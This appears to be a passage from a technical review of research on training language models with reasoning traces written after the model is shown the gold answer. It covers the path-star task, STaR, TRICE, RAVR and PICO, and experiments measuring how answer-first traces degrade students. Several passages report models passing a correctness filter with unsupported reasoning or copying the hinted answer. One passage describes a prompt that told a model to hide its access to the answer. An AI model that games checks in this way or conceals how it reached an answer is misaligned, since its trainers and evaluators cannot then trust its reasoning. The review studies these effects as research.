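Writing the path backwards turns every step into a lookup, which shows that the models could represent and learn a solution. Teacherless training is a less reliable fix. With it, the smaller models mostly couldn't fit even the training data, and GPT-2 Large scored zero on graphs with two arms and 20-node paths. Where teacherless training succeeded, the model learned the last nodes of the path first, as you would expect if it were working back from the goal.

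Further tests support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers supplied a random first step, often a wrong one, the models followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time on the five-arm graphs. When they supplied the correct first step, the small transformer almost always completed the path, even on graphs with paths of 40 nodes, so accumulating errors were not the problem. GPT-2 Large trained to predict only the first step was right 18.9% of the time, again at chance. The cheat therefore does harm by depriving the model of the supervision that the rest of the path would have provided for learning the first step. Unlike the imitation gap, which remains even when the loss is at its minimum, this failure occurs because the student doesn't reach the minimum, although the prompt contains everything it needs to do so.

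### The objective or the task?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that next-token training would fail in the same way on richer tasks that require planning, such as writing a story whose ending explains its beginning. They did not test this, and said it was unclear whether the problem affects ordinary text generation at all. Researchers have since mostly studied how much of the failure comes from the path-star task itself.

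In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure, then kept each arm's edges together in the prompt and put the question before the graph. With these changes, a standard transformer trained with teacher forcing solved the task in every trial on graphs with up to five arms. The changes made the task somewhat too easy, because they put the correct first step at a fixed distance before the goal in the edge list.

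*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found changes that let models learn the task with the edges still shuffled. Hiding or replacing some of the correct prefix helps, as does naming a goal partway along the arm or mixing arms of different lengths. Mixing lengths leaves the cheat fully available, so preventing it can't be essential. Frydenlund's explanation is that models learn a piece of the skill from short paths, and longer paths repeat that piece. The original task offers no such pieces, because every graph has the same size and the prefix reveals the intermediate steps. Frydenlund concludes that the worry about next-token training in general is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. However, the changes stopped working as the arms grew longer or more numerous.

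*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed the cheat by asking models for only the first step. Each model trained on graphs of a single depth. A small transformer learned to look ahead three steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from a few examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning turned off. Models trained directly on six-step problems stayed at chance, yet some trained on shallower problems did better than chance at up to eight steps, so they could carry out a deeper search than they could discover through training. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the backward search before answering, the models learned to solve 20-step problems within 20 training updates.

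The training objective matters even when the model can't cheat. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at each position instead of one. On graphs with two five-node paths, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they added, while training to predict one extra token reached 100%. They then used binary trees, where every step along the path requires a choice and the lookup doesn't work. Next-token training began to succeed there, but it usually needed more data or a larger model than multi-token training.

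Huang and colleagues prove why the training objective matters for a simplified two-layer transformer. Attending to the goal is a useful first step, but under next-token training the early gradient pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal and spreads it over the edge list. Adding a prediction whose target is the goal itself pulls attention towards it. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%.

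Multi-token prediction doesn't always work either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that predicted four tokens ahead failed on path-star graphs with five arms of five nodes, and only training on the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every path-star graph tested for a model trained to predict its own next internal state.

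Together, these results support a narrower claim than the one that started the debate. Teacher forcing can remove the supervision for a hard early decision, but whether the model still learns to make that decision depends on what else in the data teaches the same skill.

### What carries over to answer-conditioned traces

Teacher forcing is present whether or not the writer of a solution saw the gold answer, so by itself it can't explain why answer-conditioned traces would be worse. The difference lies in what the correct prefix contains. Suppose a trace for problem $q$ has a short opening $o$, states the answer $a$, and continues with the remaining text $s$. Its training objective splits into

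$$\log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\;+\;\log \pi_\theta(a\mid q,o)\;+\;\log \pi_\theta(s\mid q,o,a)$$

In the solution that opens with Julia's 10 spoons, the middle term covers only the number 10, which is the one thing the student has to solve for. The last term covers all the arithmetic afterwards, which the student learns with the 10 already in its context. This is a second leak on top of teacher forcing, and it closely resembles the path-star task, where one hard token comes first and makes the many after it easy. A trace that sets up $x+5-3=12$ and then solves for $x$ is more like the reversed path, where each step is easy to work out from the one before and the answer is among the easiest tokens.

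Early answers are common in practice. Lee and colleagues found that 47.4% of answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% of answer-blind ones were answer-first, meaning they stated the gold answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. Deleting the line that first states the answer recovered most of the accuracy lost to such traces, which is direct evidence that the answer's position matters. The path-star experiments involve no answer-conditioned text, so the rest of the comparison is inference.

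The comparison with path-star models also has limits. A path-star model must commit to its first step before it can write anything, while a reasoning model can write at length before answering and can revise an answer it gave too early. The reasoning model also starts with skills from earlier training. Answer-first traces should therefore lower accuracy on problems that need a written derivation, but not to chance.

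Moving the answer to the end also does not guarantee a sound trace. A writer that knows the answer can choose the one substitution that works without giving a reason. The student then has to learn a hard decision without seeing the steps that support it. Solutions written without access to the answer can have the same gap if someone has edited out the failed attempts that led to the choice.

Leaving the search in the training traces may not teach it either. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested small models on nine reasoning tasks and found that even when a program could solve a task, the models could not necessarily learn its procedure from written steps. Learnability depended on whether the task had a genuine left-to-right derivation. When a task required search, the models learned it only after the search was moved out of the trace and into a precomputed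 catalogue, which they memorized and checked against each problem.

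## Showing the answer to recover failed problems

A model that trains on its own correct traces stops improving once it solves no new problems, because the correctness filter removes the problems the model always fails. Zelikman and colleagues hit this limit while building STaR and overcame it by showing the model the reference answers to the problems it had failed.

### The STaR algorithm

STaR needs a pretrained model, a large set of problems with answers but no written reasoning, and about ten worked examples to put in the prompt. It repeats these steps until accuracy stops rising:

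1. The model writes a trace and an answer for every problem without seeing the gold answer.
2. A correctness filter keeps the traces whose answers match.
3. For each failed problem, the model tries again with the gold answer in its prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option.
4. The filter keeps the new traces that end in the gold answer, and the pipeline deletes the hint from their prompts.
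5. The original pretrained model trains on both sets of traces and becomes the model for the next round.

Because of the deletion in step 4, training proceeds "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their benchmarks included CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions with five answer options each, and GSM8K, which has grade-school math word problems.

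| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on answers without traces | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, rationalization recovered 8.5% of the training questions, or about 830, and brought GPT-J almost level with GPT-3, a model 30 times larger that scored 73.0% after training on answers alone. The GSM8K result is weak evidence about whether rationalization helps, because it recovered only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37, and the run that used it also continued for ten more rounds.

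Rationalization helped most clearly on multi-digit addition. One round of STaR with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. The model also learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without rationalization it generally had to master one length before making progress on the next. Addition suits the method because the trace is a column-by-column calculation, and a mistake in it usually produces a wrong answer that the filter can catch.

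The filter is much weaker on CommonsenseQA, where random guessing succeeds 20% of the time and simple word associations about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues found traces with correct answers and poor reasoning. Some contained remarks on the topic that didn't support the answer. Others contained only the claims that the answer must have some property and that one option had it. They warned that many such traces would pass the filter on yes-or-no questions, and left filtering them as an open problem. A hint weakens the filter further, since a model can pass it by repeating the marked option.

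An alternative is to sample more often before showing the answer. STaR makes only one low-temperature attempt per problem, so the model might solve some "failed" problems on a second try. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at higher temperatures instead of rationalization and got worse models, because more of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning. But their model could barely reason, and Lee and colleagues' later experiments, with models that reason well, favour sampling without showing the answer.

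### What the filter already provides

Let $\pi(c\mid q)$ be the probability that the model writes trace $c$ when it sees only problem $q$. Let $v(c)$ be 1 if the trace ends in the gold answer and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate on the problem is $Z=\sum_c \pi(c\mid q)\,v(c)$, and Bayes' rule gives the distribution of its traces given that the answer is right:

$$p^*(c)=\frac{\pi(c\mid q)\,v(c)}{Z}$$

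Answer-blind sampling with an exact correctness filter draws from this same distribution, because the filter removes the traces with $v(c)=0$ and leaves the others in their original proportions. A pipeline can therefore collect the model's own reasoning, conditional on reaching the right answer, without showing the answer. Each accepted trace takes $1/Z$ attempts on average.

When the prompt contains the gold answer, a language model writes the kind of text that tends to follow a request to explain a known answer. This isn't equivalent to conditioning on the answer, because the model doesn't apply Bayes' rule to its prompt. Let $h(c)$ be the distribution of hinted traces that pass the filter. To use these traces in place of samples from $p^*$, training has to multiply each trace's contribution by the importance weight $w(c)=p^*(c)/h(c)$.

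Suppose that for some problem, 80% of the correct blind traces derive the answer and 20% use a flawed shortcut, while 30% of the hinted traces derive it and 70% use a shortcut.

| Kind of correct trace | Share when blind | Share when hinted | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 80% | 30% | 0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.67 | 80% |
| Flawed shortcut | 20% | 70% | 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29 | 20% |

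A student trained on the hinted traces without weights learns to take the shortcut 70% of the time. If derivations succeed on 90% of new problems and shortcuts on 30%, this student would score 48%, while a student trained on the weighted traces would score 78%.

Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. By the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, 100 hinted traces in this example are worth about 46 blind ones. Weighting also can't make the model's reasoning sound, because it only restores the mix of traces the model would produce blind, including the 20% that take the shortcut.

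The pipeline can weight each trace by its probability under the plain prompt divided by its probability under the hinted one, without sorting traces into kinds. Scaling the weights for each problem to sum to 1 cancels $Z$.

### A proof that conditioning helps

The strongest theoretical argument for using the answer comes from Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*. They score a trace by $s(c)$, the probability that the model gives the gold answer after writing it. If $\mu$ is the average score of blind traces, Bayes' rule implies that the average score given the answer is

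$$\mu+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu}$$

This is never lower than $\mu$. If half of a model's traces lead to the answer 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, conditioning on the answer raises the average chance of reaching it from 50% to 82%.

The proof concerns the Bayesian distribution, though, and Lin and colleagues apply it to a prompted model by assuming that the model's distribution is close to the Bayesian one. A trace can also score close to 1 by simply stating the answer, since that makes the answer very likely.

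*Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) extends the result to any measure of a trace's quality, provided that quality and the chance of reaching the right answer don't vary in opposite directions. This condition usually seems to hold if quality means sound reasoning. It could fail on a multiple-choice question where eliminating odd-looking options works better than the model's error-prone derivations.

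### TRICE and the hidden trace

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, start from the objective instead of the data. They treat the trace as a latent variable, something that affects the answer but that the dataset doesn't record. Training should then maximize $\log Z$, the log-probability of reaching the gold answer by any trace. The gradient of this objective is

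$$\nabla\log Z=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p^*}\big[\nabla\log\pi(c\mid q)\big]$$

In other words, the right training data are samples from $p^*$.

Their method, TRICE, keeps one trace per problem in a memory. The model first fills the memory using a prompt that may include the answer. At each training step, it attempts a batch of problems without the answer. A correct attempt replaces the stored trace, while a wrong one leaves it in place. The model then trains on the correct traces in memory. A refinement also trains the model to make the wrong attempts less likely.

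TRICE thus keeps the hinted trace only until the model first solves the problem without seeing the answer. For a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, that takes about four attempts. If the model never solves the problem, the hinted trace stays in memory, so TRICE doesn't correct the bias on the problems where the hint is most needed.

Phan and colleagues also explain why STaR tends to make little progress on hard problems. STaR approximately maximizes $Z$ instead of $\log Z$, which multiplies each problem's gradient by its success rate. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets a fiftieth of the weight of one it solves half the time.

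They compared the methods on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, by tuning a learned prompt rather than the model's weights. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 reasoning tasks.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no traces | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Blind sampling with a correctness filter | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE beat STaR by a wide margin on both, but the margin doesn't isolate the harm done by hints, because STaR also keeps only the model's most probable trace for each problem and trains on the same set of traces many times. Phan and colleagues think the model memorized them. On GSM8K, the best method in the table never showed the model an answer.

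They had first tried explicit importance weights, but these failed. A trace's weight is the product of one factor per token, and most factors are slightly below 1, so short traces got the highest weights. The model learned to write shorter and shorter traces until some runs produced empty ones.

Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the hinted writer learned to copy the answer rather than reason backwards from it. It reasoned just as it would have without the hint, then gave the correct answer even when its reasoning had led to a different one. In one run, the hinted and blind distributions differed by 0.61 nats up to the final answer and by 42.5 nats in the answer itself (zero would mean they were identical).

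### Later methods that condition on the answer

Several groups have since tried to keep the benefit of the hint without these failures. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to sample directly from the Bayesian distribution over traces. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) applies importance weights to the unwritten thoughts behind ordinary text. This favours simple thoughts that predict the text well over thoughts that are obvious only to a writer who has seen the text.

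Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, found that a model given the answer as a hint tended to leak it into its reasoning traces. They therefore trained this model, with the hint in its prompt, to imitate successful traces written without the hint. It then wrote eight traces per problem. They weighted each trace by how often the model without the hint reached a correct answer after reading it, and by how probable the trace was without the hint compared with when the hint was given.

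On five mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.7%. The same base model averaged 51.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the original dataset, whose traces came from stronger models. When Zhou and colleagues removed the hint from the writer's prompt, the average fell to 48.2%, which is good evidence that showing the writer the answer helped. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.8% with the full method and 58.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

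It is less clear that the importance weights caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues used the geometric mean of the per-token ratios instead of their product, which is unstable for long traces. If the tokens in one 1,000-token trace are each 1% less likely without the hint, and those in another are each 2% less likely, exact weights would favour the first trace by a factor of about 25,000, while the geometric means are 0.99 and 0.98. Using the geometric mean makes training stable but leaves very little of the correction.

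*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops that part of the weight. Its experts are programs such as poker solvers, which produce excellent moves without explanations. The student receives a vague summary of the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes several explanations. Training keeps the explanations that most raise the student's probability of choosing the expert's move. This tests whether an explanation is useful to the student, but not whether the student could have written it without help.

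In a small poker game, the LeAct student's strategy diverged from the solver's by 0.72 on card ranks absent from training, compared with 2.07 for a method that sampled explanations blind and kept the best, and 2.11 for direct imitation without explanations. LeAct also trained on the solver's exact probabilities, but the blind method got worse when given the same target in another test. LeAct performed worse when its explanations were chosen at random, so the selection matters. Explanations that quoted the solver's exact numbers scored lower on average than those that didn't, which suggests that the selection did not simply favor copied answers.

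RAVR trains a single model both with and without the answer in its prompt. A trace written with the answer earns a reward only if it makes the gold answer more likely than the model's traces written without it do. A second term pulls the distribution of traces written without the answer towards the distribution of those written with it. Lin and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on general questions, and it scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 35.4% for the best competing method.

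The advantage was smaller elsewhere. Across all six benchmarks, RAVR averaged 44.8%, against 43.5% for the best alternative. When the training data were mathematics problems, it averaged 45.0% against 44.3%. On mathematics, removing the term that links the two distributions improved the results slightly. Lin and colleagues suggest that a mathematical answer adds little beyond revealing errors and signalling when the model should stop.

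### Problems the model never solves

If blind sampling works given enough attempts, the hint is needed only for problems where no realistic number of attempts is enough. When a model's success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,000, eight attempts all fail 99% of the time, and 512 attempts all fail 60% of the time.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty as filtering. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at each problem and rewards each one by how it compares with the group's average. When all the attempts fail, they all match the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) defines a hard problem as one that the starting model almost never solves in 512 attempts, and notes that training usually stalls on such problems. Zhou and colleagues show that even when some attempts succeed, GRPO favors easier problems.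 It in effect weights a problem with success rate $p$ by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so a problem solved 90% of the time counts nine times as much as one solved 10% of the time.

Showing the answer can produce usable traces for these problems. Lin and colleagues took 50 questions that their model had failed eight times each and prompted it to explain the reference answers. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated the reasoning as coherent and free of any sign of the hint in more than half of the cases. In one, the model had originally chosen hydroelectric power as the most reliable renewable source. Given the correct answer, geothermal, it compared the two more carefully and noted that water supply varies with season and location. But the prompt had told the model to hide its access to the answer, so the lack of visible signs is weak evidence that it reached the answer by reasoning.

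Importance weights may be the wrong fix here. Suppose a model derives the answer to a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and guesses it ten times in 10,000, as it might if the answer is a whole number below 1,000. Then 10 of every 11 correct blind traces are guesses, and exact weighting would push the hinted traces towards the same share of guesses. A sound hinted derivation is better training material here than most of the correct blind traces. The pipeline needs some way to check the reasoning itself.

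Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, guide the student model while it writes instead of reweighting finished traces. Their method, PICO, applies only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. A teacher model given an expert solution then helps the student write one more attempt, token by token. At each step, the student samples from the tokens that both models rank highly, in proportion to its own probabilities.

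If the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher's shortlist includes only the last two, the student picks between them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Training then multiplies the chosen token's importance ratio by 0.5, the share of the student's probability that the shortlist retained. If a shortlist would retain too little of that probability, PICO lengthens it. If that fails, the student chooses without a shortlist.

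PICO found a correct trace for up to 80% of the groups in which every attempt had failed. Averaged over six benchmarks, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 27.9% with GRPO to 32.0%. On the four mathematics benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also measured what each part contributed:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no help on failed problems | 32.7% |
| Teacher writes the extra attempt alone | 33.8% |
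| Joint writing, without importance ratios | 35.3% |
| Joint writing, with importance ratios | 37.2% |

When a teacher that had seen the solution wrote the whole trace, the gain was only 1.1 points. Most of the improvement came from keeping the trace close to what the student might have written and correcting for the remaining difference. The teacher in these runs had been trained more heavily than the student, so some of the gain may reflect the teacher's greater ability. But on simulated household and science tasks, where the same model served as teacher and student, average success still rose from 67.5% to 74.3%.

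## Measuring what the shown answer costs

Comparisons such as STaR with and without rationalization change several things at once, because showing the answer as a hint also adds problems and traces to the training set. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues reported an experiment that changed only the prompt. They had one model solve the same problems with and without the reference answer in the prompt, removed the incorrect solutions, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set of traces.

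### One change to the pipeline

The generator was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that writes a long trace before it answers. It wrote two traces per problem under each of two prompts. The blind prompt was an ordinary request to solve the problem. The conditioned prompt added the gold answer and a request for reasoning that reaches it. Lee and colleagues kept only the problems with a correct trace under both prompts, which left 935 mathematics problems. For each problem, they used the first correct trace from each prompt.

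Both students were copies of Qwen3-8B, trained with the same settings on prompts that contained only the problem. Each made a single pass through the data in batches of 48, or about 20 updates. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds. MATH-500 and AIME contain competition problems, and Minerva contains university-level ones.

| Benchmark | Blind student | Conditioned student | Penalty (points) |
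|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before either kind of training, so blind training left its score where it was and conditioned training lowered it by 16 points. In one run, the two students disagreed on 94 of the 500 problems, and the blind student was right on 86 of them. The drop also grows with difficulty, and was 20.1 points on the two hardest levels.

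The conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which might have been the real cause. As a control, Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of its conditioned counterpart and trained a third student on the shortened traces. That student scored 95.0%.

Some of the loss comes from responses that never finish. On MATH-500, 42 of the conditioned student's 500 responses had no readable answer or never finished reasoning, compared with 4 of the blind student's. But on problems that both students finished, the conditioned student still scored 7 to 10 points lower. Allowing longer responses didn't close the gap. The penalty peaked with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and was still about 16 points at 32,000.

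The matching makes the comparison clean, but it restricts the set to 935 problems that Qwen3-8B could solve within two attempts without seeing the answer. A real pipeline would have had no reason to show the model the answer to any of them.

### Seeing the answer and arguing toward it

The conditioned prompt reveals the answer and also asks for reasoning that reaches it. To separate the effects of the two, Lee and colleagues wrote three more prompts that reveal the answer but ask for something else.

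| What the prompt asked for, with the gold answer shown | Penalty on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that reaches the answer | 16.2 |
| A derivation from scratch, with the answer revealed only at the end | 4.3 |
| A solution, in two neutral wordings | 1.3 and 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore comes from instructing the model to argue toward the answer. Including a short answer in the prompt does little harm by itself. The harmful wording is easy to write by accident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates STaR's rationalization step with a prompt that gives the correct answer as 18 and asks the model to think "step by step to arrive at 18".

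The two smallest penalties are probably slightly understated. Lee and colleagues trained the neutral students with a memory-saving version of the code, and a blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in its one run. Each neutral prompt lowered scores by about 2 points relative to that student. With only one run for comparison, this could also be noise.

An explicit instruction to derive the answer did worse than no instruction. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because a model told to hold back the answer has to keep track of it, and they found that its text depended more on the answer. The two studies don't fully agree, though. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, telling the model to conceal the answer produced worse students than asking it to connect the question with the answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the derive-first prompt recovered nearly three-quarters of the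 penalty from a similar request to connect the two. Only Lee and colleagues' prompt asked for a fresh derivation, and the answers in Peng and colleagues' experiments were whole responses to open-ended questions.

Neutral wording seems to protect the data only when the model sees a bare answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test in March, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a complete correct solution and asked it only to solve the original question correctly. They then trained the model on either 800 correct responses produced this way or 800 correct responses written without help.

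| Benchmark | Before training | Unguided responses | Solution-guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |

This loss on MATH-500 is larger than the one Lee and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B using a prompt that never asked the model to justify anything. A separate comparison on 100 fairly hard problems suggests why. The table shows how the model's responses changed with what it was shown. The last column counts uses of ten words that tend to express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively".

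| Shown to the model | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model wrote a summary when it was shown the full trace, but it still reasoned at length when it was shown only the short final write-up. Kim and colleagues attribute the students' losses to the missing expressions of doubt, which they think help a model notice that it has taken a wrong path. Their supervised experiment can't establish this, because the guided training responses were also about a sixth as long as the unguided ones and may have skipped steps. The experiment also didn't include a student trained on the middle kind of response, which is closest to Lee and colleagues' neutral arms.

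A correctness filter does little to catch summaries like these. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) reports that showing Qwen3-4B a worked solution raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 71.7% to 99.2%, so the filter would pass nearly every response, even though some of the correct ones still borrowed steps from the solution without deriving them.

### The line that states the answer

Lee and colleagues suspected that the damage came from traces in which the model states the answer and then justifies it. They measured how often this happened using the answer-first rate, which excludes traces where the answer never appears in the reasoning.

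The gap between the conditioned traces (47.4%) and the blind ones (26.6%) doesn't depend much on the 20% window. The answer appeared within the first 1,000 characters in 42.0% of conditioned traces and 12.2% of blind ones.

They then divided the 935 problems by whether the conditioned trace was answer-first, and trained a separate student on each group. A direct comparison of these two students would be unfair, because problems whose answers come early might make poorer training material whoever solves them. So they also trained two students on the blind traces for the same two groups. One of the three runs gave these MATH-500 scores:

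| Group of problems | Blind student | Conditioned student | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned trace states the answer early (438) | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| Conditioned trace states it later or never (497) | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

Subtracting the blind students' difference from the conditioned students' difference removes the effect of the problems themselves:

$$(86.2-64.2)-(94.8-94.0)=21.2\ \text{points}$$

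Over three runs, this difference-in-differences averaged 16.9 points. The early traces were longer than the late ones, so the difference in length is again in the wrong direction to explain the result. Discarding the answer-first traces would be easy but would fix only part of the problem, since the others still caused a loss of 8.6 points.

In the most convincing test of the mechanism, Lee and colleagues removed the line that first states the answer from each of the 438 early traces. That line was typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the trace. A new student trained on the otherwise unchanged traces scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost, or 83%. The edited and original traces come from the same writer and cover the same problems in almost the same words, so few other explanations remain. The exact share is less certain, because students trained on the unedited traces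 scored from 64.2% to 71.8% across runs.

However, an early answer is not harmful in itself. For the same group of problems, 48.9% of the blind traces were also answer-first, and the student trained on the blind traces scored 94.0%. A blind writer that gives the answer early has presumably worked it out in a few lines and spends the rest of the trace checking it. A conditioned writer can state the number without deriving it, as in the solution that opens with Julia's 10 spoons. If that is the difference, the damage comes from the unsupported number, and its early position is only a symptom. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but training a student only on blind answer-first traces could.

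The habit also appears in the students' own responses. Lee and colleagues measured how often each student stated its eventual answer early on MATH-500, where the prompt contained no gold answer. The conditioned student did so in 48.7% of its traces, compared with 36.5% for the blind student and 38.7% for the original model. On problems that all three solved, the figures were 45.2%, 35.8% and 37.1%. Of the conditioned student's 62 wrong answers, 74.2% had appeared early, which looks like guessing followed by justification.

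This evidence is weaker than the deletion test because the conditioned student writes longer responses than the blind one, so the first 20% of its response contains more text. With a fixed number of characters instead, the difference on matched problems shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

About 20 updates seem too few for a model to lose much mathematical knowledge. Training more likely changed how soon the model commits to an answer. If so, a similarly short period of training on blind traces might undo the damage, but Lee and colleagues didn't try it.

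### Predicting the penalty for other models

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven more open models, each trained on its own traces. The second column shows the rise in the answer-first rate, in points, from the blind prompt to the conditioned one. The other columns give MATH-500 accuracy and the penalty in points.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Before training | Blind | Conditioned | Penalty |
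|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
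| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The correlation between the rise and the penalty is 0.96, so a developer can estimate the penalty before training anything by measuring the rise in a small sample of traces. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues predicted the penalty before they evaluated the students. They predicted 24.4, 17.4, 10.1 and 7.5 points and observed 29.8, 17.6, 12.2 and 8.8. All four predictions were too low, but within the stated margin of about 9 points.

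Stronger models tended to lose more, so the rise might have been a proxy for ability. The correlation is still 0.91 after controlling for accuracy before training. However, the sample is only eight models, and the 95% interval for the original correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99.

 

The penalty in the last row of the table is small because both datasets hurt that model. Blind training lowered its score from 77.8% to 65.8%, almost as much as training on the answer-shown data did, so this row isn't reassuring either.

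A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise, 45.5 points, and a predicted penalty of 47.4. Both of its students looped past the token limit, gave final answers to only 3 and 31 of the 500 problems, and scored under 5%. Lee and colleagues reasonably discarded the result, because the difference between two broken students is meaningless. The prediction therefore remains untested for rises above about 27 points.

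In the table, each model trains on traces it wrote itself. To separate writer from student, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on traces from Llama-Nemotron-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, and found penalties of 14.8 and 10.2 points. The traces therefore harm models other than the one that wrote them. When the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, the average penalty was 6.9 points, but the three runs varied too widely (16.8, −0.2 and 4.0) to support much of a conclusion.

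All of these models have open weights and between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a replication with large teachers. It used Lee and colleagues' method as a baseline, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as the teachers. Across two students and four benchmarks, the baseline scored lower than training on the teacher's ordinary reasoning in 14 of 16 comparisons, by about 2 points on average and 5.1 at most. It beat the untrained student in all 16. But Yu and colleagues describe the baseline as covering both the blind and the conditioned prompts and don't specify which produced the scores, so the result is only loosely consistent with a penalty.

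Every student here also learned by supervised fine-tuning, so neither the size of the penalty nor its sign carries over automatically to preference training.

### Code and multiple choice

For programming problems, the gold answer is a reference program and the correctness filter is a set of tests. Qwen3-8B solved 379 training problems both with and without the reference in view. On the benchmark MBPP+, the blind student passed 68.3% of problems and the conditioned student passed 58.8%. The penalty ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across the three runs. On a second benchmark, HumanEval+, the penalty was 9.2 points, but that is only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

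Of the conditioned traces, 92.1% repeated a fragment of the reference program word for word, compared with 12.2% of the blind traces. Here the conditioned traces were longer on average, and cutting the blind traces to match again made no difference.

The penalty disappeared on multiple-choice questions. The blind and conditioned mathematics students scored 54.8% and 54.0%, respectively, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 37.6% and 40.2% on GPQA-Diamond. Neither difference is distinguishable from noise. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of derivation needed to choose an option.

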